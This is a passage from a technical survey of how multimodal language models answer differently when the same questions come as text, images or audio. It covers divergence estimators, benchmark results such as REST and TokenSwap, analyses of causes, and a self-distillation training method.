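Even with only one answer per item, a classifier can learn a pattern across thousands of items, such as a tendency to choose A more often from images. It should also take the item and its rendering as input, since the direction of the change may depend on them. If the changes follow no pattern, as when two invoices swap answers, the classifier can learn them only from several answers to the same item. A low bound therefore does not show that the gap is small, because the classifier may be weak.

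Detecting rare differences requires a further adjustment. Michel and Näf simulated two distributions that differed in only 1% of cases and drew 10,000 samples from each. With a classifier that always chose the more probable source, a permutation test did not detect the difference (p = 0.65). When the classifier named the unusual source only if that source's estimated probability exceeded 0.7, it named it for 75 samples from that source and 13 from the other, and the p-value fell to 0.0009. A model that refuses one scan in a hundred but never refuses typed text would pose the same problem. The evaluator has to choose the cutoff on separate data or use Michel and Näf's method, which tries all cutoffs and corrects for the search.

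### Reasoning and free text

For a model that reasons before answering, the predictive distribution averages over everything it might write on the way:

P(answer) = sum over all reasonings of P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

Option probabilities read after a single reasoning show only how likely each answer is given that reasoning. After a long reasoning in favor of Mercury, a model will usually give option A (Mercury) a probability close to 1, even if half of its other attempts would have ended with Venus. Comparing one reasoning per form is therefore hardly better than comparing one sampled answer per form, and the evaluator needs many complete replies from each. If probabilities are available after each reasoning, averaging them reduces the noise somewhat, but not by much when they are all near 0 or 1.

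Open questions have no fixed list of outcomes. Ten long replies are usually ten different strings, so a plug-in estimate on the exact wording would be 1 for almost any pair of samples. One remedy is to group replies by meaning. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026), which is unrelated to VISTA-Bench, does this to compare six models' answers to the same images. It collects ten replies per prompt from each model and pools them. A language model, Qwen3-4B, then checks every pair of replies, and two replies are linked if it judges that each follows from the other. Each set of linked replies forms one group, and a model's distribution is the share of its replies in each group.

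The same procedure can compare text and image inputs. The evaluator pools both sets of replies to one question, groups them, and calculates the total variation distance between the text and image replies' shares across the groups. The baselines and tests stay the same. Refusals need their own group. In Liao and colleagues' audit, Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of one set of questions that the other models answered.

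Grouping errors can raise or lower the measured gap. If reply 1 matches reply 2 and reply 2 matches reply 3, all three end up in one group even if 1 and 3 disagree. Such merging can only lower the true distance. A judge that is too strict splits equivalent replies, which raises the number of outcomes and with it the upward bias. It may also treat "The picture shows Venus" and "It is Venus" as different answers, which would count a difference in wording between the two forms as a difference in answers. Checking a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, with pairs from within each form and across forms, would show whether this happens.

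### Per-token divergence along a reference answer

Another approach avoids sampling by comparing the model's probabilities under the two forms, one token at a time. Udandarao and colleagues used it for spoken and typed questions, and it works the same way for images. They gave the model each question in one form, followed by the first *i* − 1 tokens of the correct text answer, and recorded its probabilities for token *i*. They then did the same with the other form. This technique is called teacher forcing because the correct answer replaces whatever the model would have written.

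At each position they calculated the KL divergence in both directions and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They averaged these values over the tokens of an answer and then over the questions. The table gives the results, on a test called Spoken-Web-Questions, for three versions of a model with 3.8 billion parameters that had learned from differently prepared data:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
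|---|---|---|---|
| KL from speech to text | 2.07 | 1.68 | 1.90 |
| KL from text to speech | 2.78 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Udandarao and colleagues conclude that their changes to the data consistently bring the two forms closer. Two of the measures support this on all three of their tests, but the KL divergence from speech to text rises between versions 2 and 3 on two of the tests. This divergence is especially sensitive to tokens that are likely after the spoken question and almost impossible after the typed one, so version 3 may have become worse on those tokens while improving overall. Anyone who reports KL in only one direction could miss such a change.

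The method needs no repeated answers and has no sampling bias within an item, but it doesn't measure the cross-modal gap itself. If the spoken question makes the model likely to begin with the wrong river, teacher forcing supplies the right one, and the predictions for the remaining tokens may then match perfectly. Averaging over tokens dilutes the difference. An answer of five tokens with a total variation distance of 0.40 at the first token and 0 at the other four has an average of 0.08, although the form of the question changes the probability of some set of replies by at least 0.40. The method can also overstate the gap when one form makes the model more likely to open with "The" but the answer stays the same.

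Per-token KL divergences can be used to compare whole replies if they are computed along replies the model itself generates. The evaluator samples many replies from the model given the text, sums the per-token KL divergences from text to image along each reply, and averages the sums. This average estimates the KL divergence between the two distributions of complete replies, and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality converts it into an upper bound on their total variation distance. For long replies, the sum is usually so large that the bound is close to 1, so the evaluator has to compare the final answers separately.

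## What benchmarks have found

Most published benchmarks report accuracy or agreement from single answers, not the cross-modal gap. Their results still show how much models' answers depend on whether the input is an image or text, and sometimes they are enough to place the size of the gap within a narrow range. The newest models covered here, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out before mid-2026, so the scores may not hold for current models.

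### GPT-4V in 2023 and 2024

The earliest results come from 2023, when Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4V typed questions and images of the same questions in separate sessions. Their consistency score was the share of questions where both answers were right or both were wrong, so two different wrong answers counted as consistent.

| Task | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from image | Both right or both wrong |
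|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| Common-sense questions | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 96% | 54% | 58% |
| Equations | 80% | 58% | 62% |
| Coloured circles and arrows | 29% | 25% | 77% |

On school maths, GPT-4V's accuracy was 42 points lower from images than from text, and it answered 42% of the problems correctly in only one format. The problems it solved from the image were therefore all ones it also solved from the text. On the common-sense questions, the two accuracies were close, but GPT-4V answered about 8% of the questions correctly only from the text and 12% only from the image.

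In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4V without allowing reasoning steps, and it scored 40% on GSM8K from text and 36% from images. The ban on reasoning probably explains most of the text score's fall from 96% to 40%, which nearly closed the accuracy gap between text and images. On reading passages from MMLU, the model still scored 100% from text and 74% from images.

If the 2024 consistency score of 0.92 on GSM8K is the share of identical answers, it is surprisingly high for open-ended questions. The model solved at most 36% of the problems in both forms, so it must have given the same wrong number twice on at least 56% of them. The score would be easier to explain if the researchers had again counted any two wrong answers as consistent, even different ones.

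### REST: fifteen models and four sets of questions

REST (2025), by van Sprang and colleagues, covers many more models. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered the same way in text, image and mixed form, counting only questions it transcribed correctly.

| Model | Average | MMLU | ARC | School maths | Equation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 85.8 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
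| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 84.5 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7 | 83.3 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 69.1 |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4 | 81.7 | 93.8 | 87.5 | 50.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.8 | 69.8 | 87.7 | 82.4 | 63.3 |
| Mistral-Small | 73.6 | 75.8 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 82.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6 | 73.8 | 86.2 | 73.8 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 74.9 | 87.6 | 41.4 | 13.3 |
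| Gemma-3-4B | 53.9 | 53.3 | 65.0 | 55.4 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 35.9 | 42.6 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 0.7 |
| InternVL3-2B | 32.9 | 46.1 | 62.0 | 19.0 | 4.7 |
| Phi-3.5 | 19.4 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 8.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 20.3 | 0.0 |

The 150 equation puzzles count as much toward the average as each of the other sets, and they account for much of the spread between models. The nine highest-ranked models range from 86% to 94% on ARC, but from 13% to 92% on the puzzles.

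The lowest scores may partly reflect the prompts. The multiple-choice prompts include a sample letter that differs between the forms, so a model that tends to copy it would give inconsistent answers for that reason alone. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's answers matched on 2.3% of the MMLU questions, less than the 6.25% expected from random choices. Phi-4's answers matched three times as often on open maths problems as on multiple-choice ARC questions, although chance agreement is far more likely with four options. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's average also includes a zero for the equation puzzles because the model failed to transcribe any of them.

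Van Sprang and colleagues ran the models at the top of the table with little or no extended reasoning, setting GPT-5-mini to minimal reasoning effort and turning off the thinking modes of Claude Haiku and Gemini. Every prompt still asked for step-by-step work. GPT-5-mini has no temperature setting, so some of its mismatches may be random.

Larger models were hardly more consistent. InternVL3's consistency rose from 78.4% with 14 billion parameters to 80.8% with 78 billion, while Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 84.7% with 32 billion to 83.7% with 72 billion.

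Most models were more accurate from text than from images. Across 15 models and four question sets, accuracy was higher from text in 44 of 60 comparisons, higher from images in 15, and tied in one. On school maths, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 79.4% from text and 50.5% from images, while InternVL3-14B scored 91.2% from text and 93.0% from images.

Van Sprang and colleagues wrote the equation puzzles partly to check whether models do better on text only because the typed questions were in their training data. They conclude that models still do better on text when the material is new. The evidence is thin, since only nine of the fifteen models did better with text on the puzzles, sometimes by a single puzzle. Familiarity with the older questions could therefore explain part of the advantage.

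A smaller experiment presented each chess position as a photograph of a real board, a computer-drawn board and a text description. Six models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the white bishop could capture a black pawn in one move. The share of questions a model answered the same way in all three formats ranged from 58.5% for InternVL3-14B to 77.5% for GPT-5-mini. Random answers would agree 25% of the time.

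GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 61.5% with photographs, 94.0% with drawings and 96.4% with text. The gap between photographs and text means that at least 34.9% of the answers changed, but an agreement rate of 77.5% would mean that at most 22.5% did, so the accuracy and agreement figures cannot cover the same questions. Perhaps the agreement rate covers only the positions that the model read correctly.

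### Equal accuracy with different answers

Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 48.0% of the equation puzzles from text, 48.7% from images and 46.0% in the mixed form, but it gave the same answer in all three forms for 24.7% of the puzzles.

The other published scores make it possible to reconstruct how many of the 150 puzzles it solved in each number of forms:

| Solved in | Puzzles |
|---|---|
| All three forms | 37 |
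| Exactly two forms | 33 |
| Exactly one form | 37 |
| No form | 43 |

The model gave the same answer in all three forms for 37 puzzles (24.7%), and all 37 answers were correct. If it had solved the same puzzles each time, it could have solved 46% in all three forms. If success in one form had no bearing on success in another, it would have solved about 11%. The actual figure is closer to 11%.

From these counts, exactly one of the text and image answers was right on somewhere between 5 and 69 puzzles. The range is wide because the counts don't show which two forms were solved for the 33 puzzles solved in exactly two. If those puzzles were split evenly among the three pairs of forms, the number would be 49, or 33%.

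On open questions like these, two wrong answers rarely match, so a model that solves few puzzles will have a low agreement rate even if it treats text and images alike. Van Sprang and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMMU, a test of questions about images, generally scored higher on REST.

### TokenSwap: pictures in place of words

For TokenSwap (July 2026), Hua and colleagues replaced words and phrases in 1,516 MMLU questions with 6,946 pictures, about 4.6 per question.

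Gemini-2.0-Flash chose which words to replace with pictures, a Gemini image generator drew the pictures, and Gemini-2.0-Flash then checked each one in context. A question stayed in the benchmark only if Gemini-2.0-Flash answered it correctly from the original text, failed when the chosen words were missing, and succeeded when captions replaced the pictures.

All 42 models that Hua and colleagues tested did worse with the pictures. The accuracy gap ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini-3-Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B and averaged 19.6. The average was 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others. Qwen3-VL-4B, for instance, had a gap of 18.4 points in its ordinary version and 10.9 in its reasoning version.

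Gemini-3-Flash has the smallest gap partly because its text score, 92.5%, is lower than those of other leading models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher both from text (98.4%) and with pictures (92.6%), but its gap was larger, at 5.7 points. The gap also depends on the model used to filter the benchmark, and Gemini-3-Flash's rose to 7.7 points when Hua and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with GPT-5-mini as the filtering model. The nine models they retested kept the same order, although the top three were now within one point of each other.

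Two controls help explain the drop. In the first, the researchers restored the full text and put blank white images of the same size before it, so the input was about as long as with the pictures. In the second, they replaced each chosen word with an image of the word itself. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Text | Text plus white images | Words as rendered images | Words as pictures |
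|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 88.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 88.9 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7 | 71.4 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 93.8 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| InternVL3-1B | 50.2 | 49.3 | 29.7 | 28.4 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

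The white images changed accuracy by at most one point, so longer input alone does not explain the drop. Rendered words lowered the accuracy of seven of the models by 0.4 to 7 points, much less than the pictures did, so most of their drop with pictures comes from working out what a picture stands for. InternVL3-1B and LLaVA-OV-7B lost nearly as much accuracy with rendered words as with pictures, so they already had trouble with text in images.

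Words rendered as images are better than pictures for testing a model on equal content, because a picture can leave the intended word in doubt. In a check of 213 pictures, two people chose the right concept from four options 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. Hua and colleagues call these figures conservative, but they also note that the wrong options were fairly easy to rule out, which would make the figures too high. If people identified 92% of pictures correctly and their errors were spread at random, about a third of the questions would contain at least one picture that a person misidentifies. The true share is probably smaller because the errors clustered in specialised subjects such as virology and chemistry.

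Models scored an average of 4.6 points higher with generated pictures than with pictures from an existing collection on the 376 questions that had both. Generated pictures usually show little besides the intended object.

A small gap on one benchmark may not predict a small gap on another. Across eight models tested on both TokenSwap and SEAM, which uses notations such as chess positions and chemical structures, the accuracy gaps on the two benchmarks were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). The accuracies correlated strongly, at 0.81 for text and 0.91 for images. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion, and some scored only 30% to 35% on SEAM with either text or images, which leaves little room for a drop.

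### When evidence contradicts a model's memory

So far, models have mostly been more accurate with text than with images. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, September 2026) instead examines whether 13 models are more likely to accept what a passage says when it is presented as text or as an image of that text.

Each model first answered a multiple-choice question five times without any passage, and the question was kept only if all five answers matched. The matching answer showed what the model remembered. The model then received a passage supporting a different answer, once as text and once as a rendered image, and answered an open question three times per form. It counted as following the passage only if all three replies gave the passage's answer. In some cases the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong, so following the passage was not always a mistake.

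The score compares the two following rates:

G = 100 × (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate)

A positive score means that the model followed the image more often than the text. The score depends on the ratio of the two rates, not on their difference in percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 43 means that it followed the image 2.5 times as often as the text, which could be 50% against 20% or 5% against 2%.

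Requiring three matching replies can also enlarge the difference. If a model follows a passage 90% of the time from an image and 80% from text, and its replies are independent, the chances that it does so three times in a row are 73% and 51%. G then rises from about 6 to 17.

The table shows six of the models. ConflictQA uses passages written by a language model, and NQ-Swap uses real passages in which another name or term replaces the answer. For the last two columns, each model received a text and an image together. The two supported different answers, and both answers contradicted the model's memory.

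| Model | ConflictQA, one passage | NQ-Swap, one passage | ConflictQA, image then text | ConflictQA, text then image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 23 | 79 | 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | −15 | 4 | −19 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2 | 13 | −38 | 79 |
| InternVL3-8B | −1 | 3 | −93 | 59 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −9 | −34 | −95 | −95 |

With one passage, nine of the 13 models leaned towards the image on each dataset. Lee and colleagues call this preference weak but pervasive. "Weak" fits most of the models, though clearly not Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight of the 13 had values between −5 and 5 on ConflictQA, meaning that they followed one form at most about 10% more often than the other.

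When two passages conflicted, one shown as an image and the other as text, reversing their order changed which form eight models preferred on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap. In 12 of these 14 cases, the model favoured whichever passage came last. Lee and colleagues describe the preference as essentially arbitrary, but much of the instability may come from position rather than modality. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the image and LLaVA the text in either order.

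Only the single-passage experiment compares the same content across text and image. In the two-passage experiment, the text and image support different answers, so it measures which source a model relies on rather than its cross-modal gap.

### Audio and video

Some benchmarks extend the comparison to sound and video. Omni×R, from 2024, presents questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as text, images, video and audio. Van Sprang and colleagues note that it tests only closed models and does not separate reading errors from inconsistent reasoning. XModBench, from 2025, compares text, vision and audio, according to Hua and colleagues. The cross-modal gap is defined the same way for sound and video, but each needs its own controls. For speech, one would check whether the model can transcribe the recording, and for video, whether the sampled frames still contain the same text.

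### What the scores reveal about the gap

The main scores in all these image studies are accuracies, agreement rates or following rates, not average total variation distances. Even so, accuracy alone sets limits on the gap when each question has a single right answer:

|text accuracy − image accuracy| ≤ gap ≤ text error rate + image error rate

The lower limit on how often the image and text answers differ is the accuracy gap. The upper limit holds because two right answers to the same question match, so the answers can differ only where at least one is wrong. These limits are close together when a model is nearly always right, but almost useless when it is right half the time.

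For REST, the three-way disagreement rate is a further upper limit. The table combines these limits, leaving aside sampling error.

| Model and test | Published scores | Possible text–image gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, school maths (2023) | 96% text, 54% image, 58% both right or both wrong | 0.42 to 0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini, MMLU in REST (2025) | 89.3% text, 87.8% image, 85.8% three-way agreement | 0.015 to 0.142 |
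| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, equation puzzles in REST (2025) | 48.0% text, 48.7% image, 24.7% three-way agreement | 0.03 to 0.75 |
| GPT-5.1, rendered words in TokenSwap (2026) | 98.0% text, 97.6% image | 0.004 to 0.044 |
| GPT-5.1, pictures in TokenSwap (2026) | 98.0% text, 90.3% image | 0.077 to 0.117 |

TokenSwap's lenient scoring makes its upper limits slightly uncertain. A reply counts as right if either the first or the last option letter in it is correct, so "A possible answer is C" would pass whether the right answer was A or C.

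Three-way agreement gives a closer estimate of the average disagreement across all three pairs of forms than of the disagreement between text and image alone. When three answers are not all the same, at least two of the three pairs differ, so the average disagreement per pair is between two thirds of the three-way disagreement and all of it. GPT-5-mini lacked full agreement on 9.3% of the questions in REST as a whole, so its average disagreement per pair was between 6.2% and 9.3%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the equation puzzles, the average was at least 50%.

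If researchers published each model's answer to every question, anyone could count how often the text and image answers differ, which would remove most of this uncertainty. Van Sprang and colleagues have promised to release their model outputs. For models run at temperature 0, the count would measure the gap only at that setting.

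## Why the answers differ, and what training changes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model answers differently when the same content is given as an image instead of text. The model may misread characters in the image, reason less than it does with text, receive too few vision tokens, have been trained on the text versions of the benchmark questions, or represent images and text differently internally. Several of these causes can operate at once, but each can be tested by experiment.

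### Misread characters

If misreading were the main cause, a model should do about as well with a picture as with typed text once it has transcribed the picture correctly. Sun and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 and six open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used seven benchmarks. MMLU, ARC, GPQA (graduate-level science), GSM8K and HumanEval (Python programming) exist only as text, so the researchers rendered them. QASPER and SQuAD ask about real pages, from scientific articles and from Wikipedia. The models received the material in five ways:

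- **Text:** everything is typed.
- **Image only:** the picture contains the instruction as well as the question.
- **Image and instruction:** the picture contains the question, and the instruction is typed.
- **One-pass transcription:** a typed instruction tells the model to copy the text from the picture and then solve the task, all in one reply.
- **Two-pass transcription:** the model only copies the text, then receives its own copy as a new typed question.

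The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Model | Text | Image only | Image and instruction | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 18.0 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 0.0 | 87.9 |
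| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 20.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 55.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B solved 30.7% of the problems from the image but 94.8% from its own transcripts of such images. The model can evidently read the images well enough, so misreading does not explain its low score on them.

However, two-pass transcription changes more than the source of the characters. InternVL3-8B and Pixtral both did better with their own transcripts than with the original text, even though a transcript can't contain more information than the original. The wording or layout of the second request probably changed their answers. On ARC, InternVL3-8B instead fell from 90.3% with the image to 70.7% with its transcripts.

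The zeros for one-pass transcription are also unlikely to reflect ability. InternVL3-8B and Pixtral scored 0% with this method on ARC too, where random guessing would get about a quarter of the answers right. The models may have stopped after copying the text, or answered in a form that the scoring program did not recognise.

Van Sprang and colleagues ran a similar one-pass test on REST. The table shows the change in a model's accuracy on images, in percentage points, when it had to transcribe the question before solving it. It includes only questions that the model had transcribed correctly in a separate request.

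| Model | MMLU | ARC | School maths | Equation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +1.2 | +1.1 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Phi-4 | +2.2 | +9.0 | +6.2 | −4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −0.3 | +0.2 | +9.1 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −3.5 | −2.5 | +0.4 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −5.0 | −2.1 | −0.4 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | −13.1 | −12.8 | −3.4 | −1.3 |

Across these and three other models, accuracy rose in 15 comparisons, fell in 19 and stayed the same in two. The models could already copy these questions, so a transcript could correct few reading errors. Van Sprang and colleagues take the mixed results as further evidence that reading errors are not the cause, but the test mainly shows whether having the words as text tokens helps a model. It sometimes does, as when Qwen2.5-VL-32B rose from 75.2% to 85.3% on the equation puzzles, close to its 87.2% from typed text.

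### Shorter reasoning on images

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to models reasoning less when they get only an image. Qwen3-VL-8B's replies averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images, and Pixtral's averaged 115 and 23. A 32-character reply is too short to include a calculation in several steps.

The researchers built a classification of errors from the models' replies. GPT-5.2 described the failure in each of 1,000 wrong answers, which produced 415 labels. It then sorted more errors and proposed new or merged labels, subject to a person's approval, until 50 errors in a row needed no new label. An expert grouped the labels into categories. The researchers then classified 4,195 errors, up to 150 for each combination of model and dataset.

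Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors with text and 16.7% with images. The share of format errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. Sun and colleagues conclude that images leave a model's knowledge and logic intact but suppress the written steps that would catch mistakes.

These are shares of the errors, though, not of the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B got 6% of the GSM8K problems wrong from text and 69% wrong from images. If reasoning errors made up the same share of both totals, the model would make more than ten times as many of them from images. When a reply is only a wrong number, it is also hard to tell whether the model miscalculated, misread a digit or misunderstood the question.

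A comparison with REST supports the importance of written reasoning, because the prompt seems to have affected accuracy far more than the modality did. With REST's step-by-step prompts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 84.4% of its school maths problems from text and 82.1% from images. In Sun and colleagues' test, the same model solved 19.5% of a similar set from text and 24.8% from images.

Shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because some models in REST still did much worse with images even though they were told to work step by step. On SQuAD, GPT-5.2 scored 97.5% with typed passages and 71.7% with images alone. These questions mostly require finding a phrase in a passage, so accuracy could depend heavily on finding the right place on a dense page and should depend little on long reasoning. Images also don't always shorten replies. In Ge's tests, Qwen3.8-27B wrote more when an article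 came as an image.

### Training on a model's own text reasoning

Short replies and wrong answers may occur together without one causing the other. Sun and colleagues tested the link more directly by training models to reason about images as they do about text, a method they call self-distillation:

1. Give the model the training questions as text and record its reasoning.
2. Keep only the replies with the right final answer.
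3. Pair each reply with an image of its question.
4. Train the model to produce that reply when it sees the image.

The vision encoder stayed fixed, and training updated only a small set of added weights in the language backbone, a technique called LoRA. After Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on GSM8K, its accuracy on images of the problems rose from 30.71% to 92.72%, and its accuracy on text rose from 93.56% to 94.09%.

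The next table gives the difference between text and image accuracy, in percentage points and ignoring sign, before and after training.

| Model and training set | GSM8K | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 62.9 | 0.7 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on GSM8K | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on MMLU | 8.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3-8B, before | 35.5 | 2.0 | 25.9 |
| InternVL3-8B, trained on GSM8K | 0.2 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
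| InternVL3-8B, trained on MMLU | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The effect carries over to other tasks. Training on MMLU removed most of the difference on school maths, and training on school maths raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy on MMLU questions shown as images from 33.9% to 68.0%. Its accuracy on typed MMLU questions also rose, from 59.8% to 75.2%, so the model seems to have learned a general habit, such as working in steps or finishing with a clear answer. Performance on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about pictures in 30 academic subjects, changed little.

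Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder and backbone together, once with the replies that had wrong answers filtered out and once with them kept. Keeping them lowered image accuracy only from 92.6% to 91.3%. The researchers suggest that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its correctness. But this model solves about 94% of typed GSM8K problems, so there were probably few wrong replies to filter out. Keeping wrong replies might lower accuracy more for a model that is often wrong.

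The other experiment kept the backbone fixed and trained only the vision encoder. Image accuracy still reached 85.3%, a gain 88% as large as the one from training the backbone. The original backbone could therefore solve most of the problems from images once it received different vision tokens, although Sun and colleagues call adapting the language model "the key factor".

Self-distillation also trains a model on images like those in the test, so some of the improvement may come from better reading. Training on the same images with only the final answers would help separate this effect from that of the written steps. If accuracy then rose much less, most of the improvement would be due to the written steps.

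### The number of vision tokens

The encoder can also lose information by compressing an image into too few vision tokens. But the number of tokens alone predicts little. At 50 DPI, Qwen2.5-VL-32B received an average of 104 vision tokens for questions that take 142 text tokens, and its accuracy was 1.8% higher with the images than with text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B received similar numbers of tokens and did clearly worse with the images. InternVL3-14B, the most consistent model on REST+, used about ten times as many vision tokens as text tokens.

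Resolution matters mainly when it is very low. Across all REST+ questions, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's agreement rate was 71.2% at 50 DPI, 78.1% at 100 and 79.5% at 200. The share of images it transcribed perfectly rose from 77.8% at 50 DPI to 95.5% at 100, but only to 96.9% at 200. InternVL3-14B's agreement rate also rose, from 75.3% at 50 DPI to 79.9% at 200, even though it uses the same number of vision tokens at every resolution. Sharper characters must therefore help in some way other than adding tokens.

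Sun and colleagues found a similar threshold on ARC. Most models kept their accuracy at half the original image resolution but lost it quickly below that.

### Familiarity with typed benchmarks

Models may do better with text partly because they saw the typed benchmark questions during training. Averaged over the fifteen models, scores were higher with text by 6.1 points on MMLU, 5.4 on ARC and 7.5 on school maths, but by only 1.0 on REST's equation puzzles, which no model could have seen before.

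One small model, InternVL3-2B, strongly affects the last figure because it solved 14.0% of the puzzles from text but 33.3% from images. Without it, the average advantage of text on the puzzles is 2.5 points, still less than half of any of the other figures.

Familiarity is only one possible reason for the difference. The puzzles are also easy to read as images, and several models solved almost none of them in any form. A better test would use newly written questions that match the old benchmarks in kind, length and difficulty.

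### Similar embeddings and matching answers

Van Sprang and colleagues also examined how open models represent images and text internally. They took 1,000 examples from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and gave the models each photograph, its typed label and a picture of the written label. For each input, they averaged the token vectors at every layer, then compared these averages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

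A model's similarity score is the share of images whose most similar text is the right one, measured at the layer where this share is highest. Models with higher scores tended to have higher agreement rates on REST.

This score does not measure the embedding gap. Image and text vectors can form two distant clusters and still score 100%, as long as each image vector is more similar to its own label than to any other. The correlation therefore does not establish van Sprang and colleagues' suggestion that models become inconsistent because the clusters are far apart.

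A correlation across models can help predict how consistent another model of the same kind will be. It can't show that similar vectors cause matching answers, because better training could produce both. It also may not hold within a single model. Suppose model A has a similarity of 0.9 on every question and an agreement rate of 90%, and model B has a similarity of 0.5 on every question and an agreement rate of 50%. The two measures match perfectly across the models, but similarity doesn't help predict which questions either model will answer inconsistently. As a stronger test, Van Sprang and colleagues propose training a model to make the vectors more similar and seeing whether its agreement rate rises.

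### How late a model uses an image

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) look for the source of the difference in how image and text tokens enter the backbone. Image tokens have already been processed by the vision encoder, so they carry a lot of meaning from the start. A text token's first vector represents little beyond the word's form, and the token acquires its meaning in context layer by layer. In PaliGemma-3B, a small model with 18 layers, the nearest neighbours of a word's first vector were mostly variants of the same word, while image patches were already close to patches showing related things.

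Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that the early layers mostly process the text and that the model retrieves information from the image in later layers. If this also holds for pictures of text, the model would have fewer layers left to work on a question in an image than on a typed one. Written reasoning could make up for this, because each new token gives the model another pass through all its layers.

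Their experiments support this only weakly. In one, they overwrote the internal vectors in the last three layers with vectors from early layers. This barely changed the output when done at the image positions (a KL divergence of 0.20) but changed it drastically at the text positions (34.23). But the text positions include the last one, from which the model computes its next token, so overwriting them was bound to have a large effect. The changed image vectors had at most three layers left to affect the output.

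They also found that each vision token received much less attention than each text token. Attention is the weight that one position gives to information from another. But there are far more vision tokens. At an average weight of 0.0005, an image's 1,024 tokens would together receive about half of the attention.

When Shanbhag and colleagues replaced some vision tokens with the most similar text tokens, the model attended more to those positions. They attribute this to text tokens requiring more processing. The backbone may instead attend more to text vectors because it was originally trained on text.

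The study used small models and, for most analyses, 100 to 200 captioned photographs. It did not compare answers to questions rendered as images with answers to questions typed as text. Late use of the image is a plausible cause of the cross-modal gap, but this still needs a direct test.

### Directions that carry the answer

Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, separate what predicts a disagreement from what can produce one. They compare audio with images, not images with text. Their three models, Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5, answered multiple-choice questions from a recording or from a matching picture. The analysis has four steps:

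1. At each layer, record the vector *h* at the position where the model chooses its letter, once for the recording and once for the picture.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict from *h* which letter the model chooses. Only the differences between the four letters' scores matter, so the classifier's weights define three *answer directions*.
3. Remove the part of each *h* that lies along the answer directions.
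4. From what remains of the two vectors, and from the difference between them, train another linear classifier to predict whether the two answers differ. Its weights reduce to two main *disagreement directions*.

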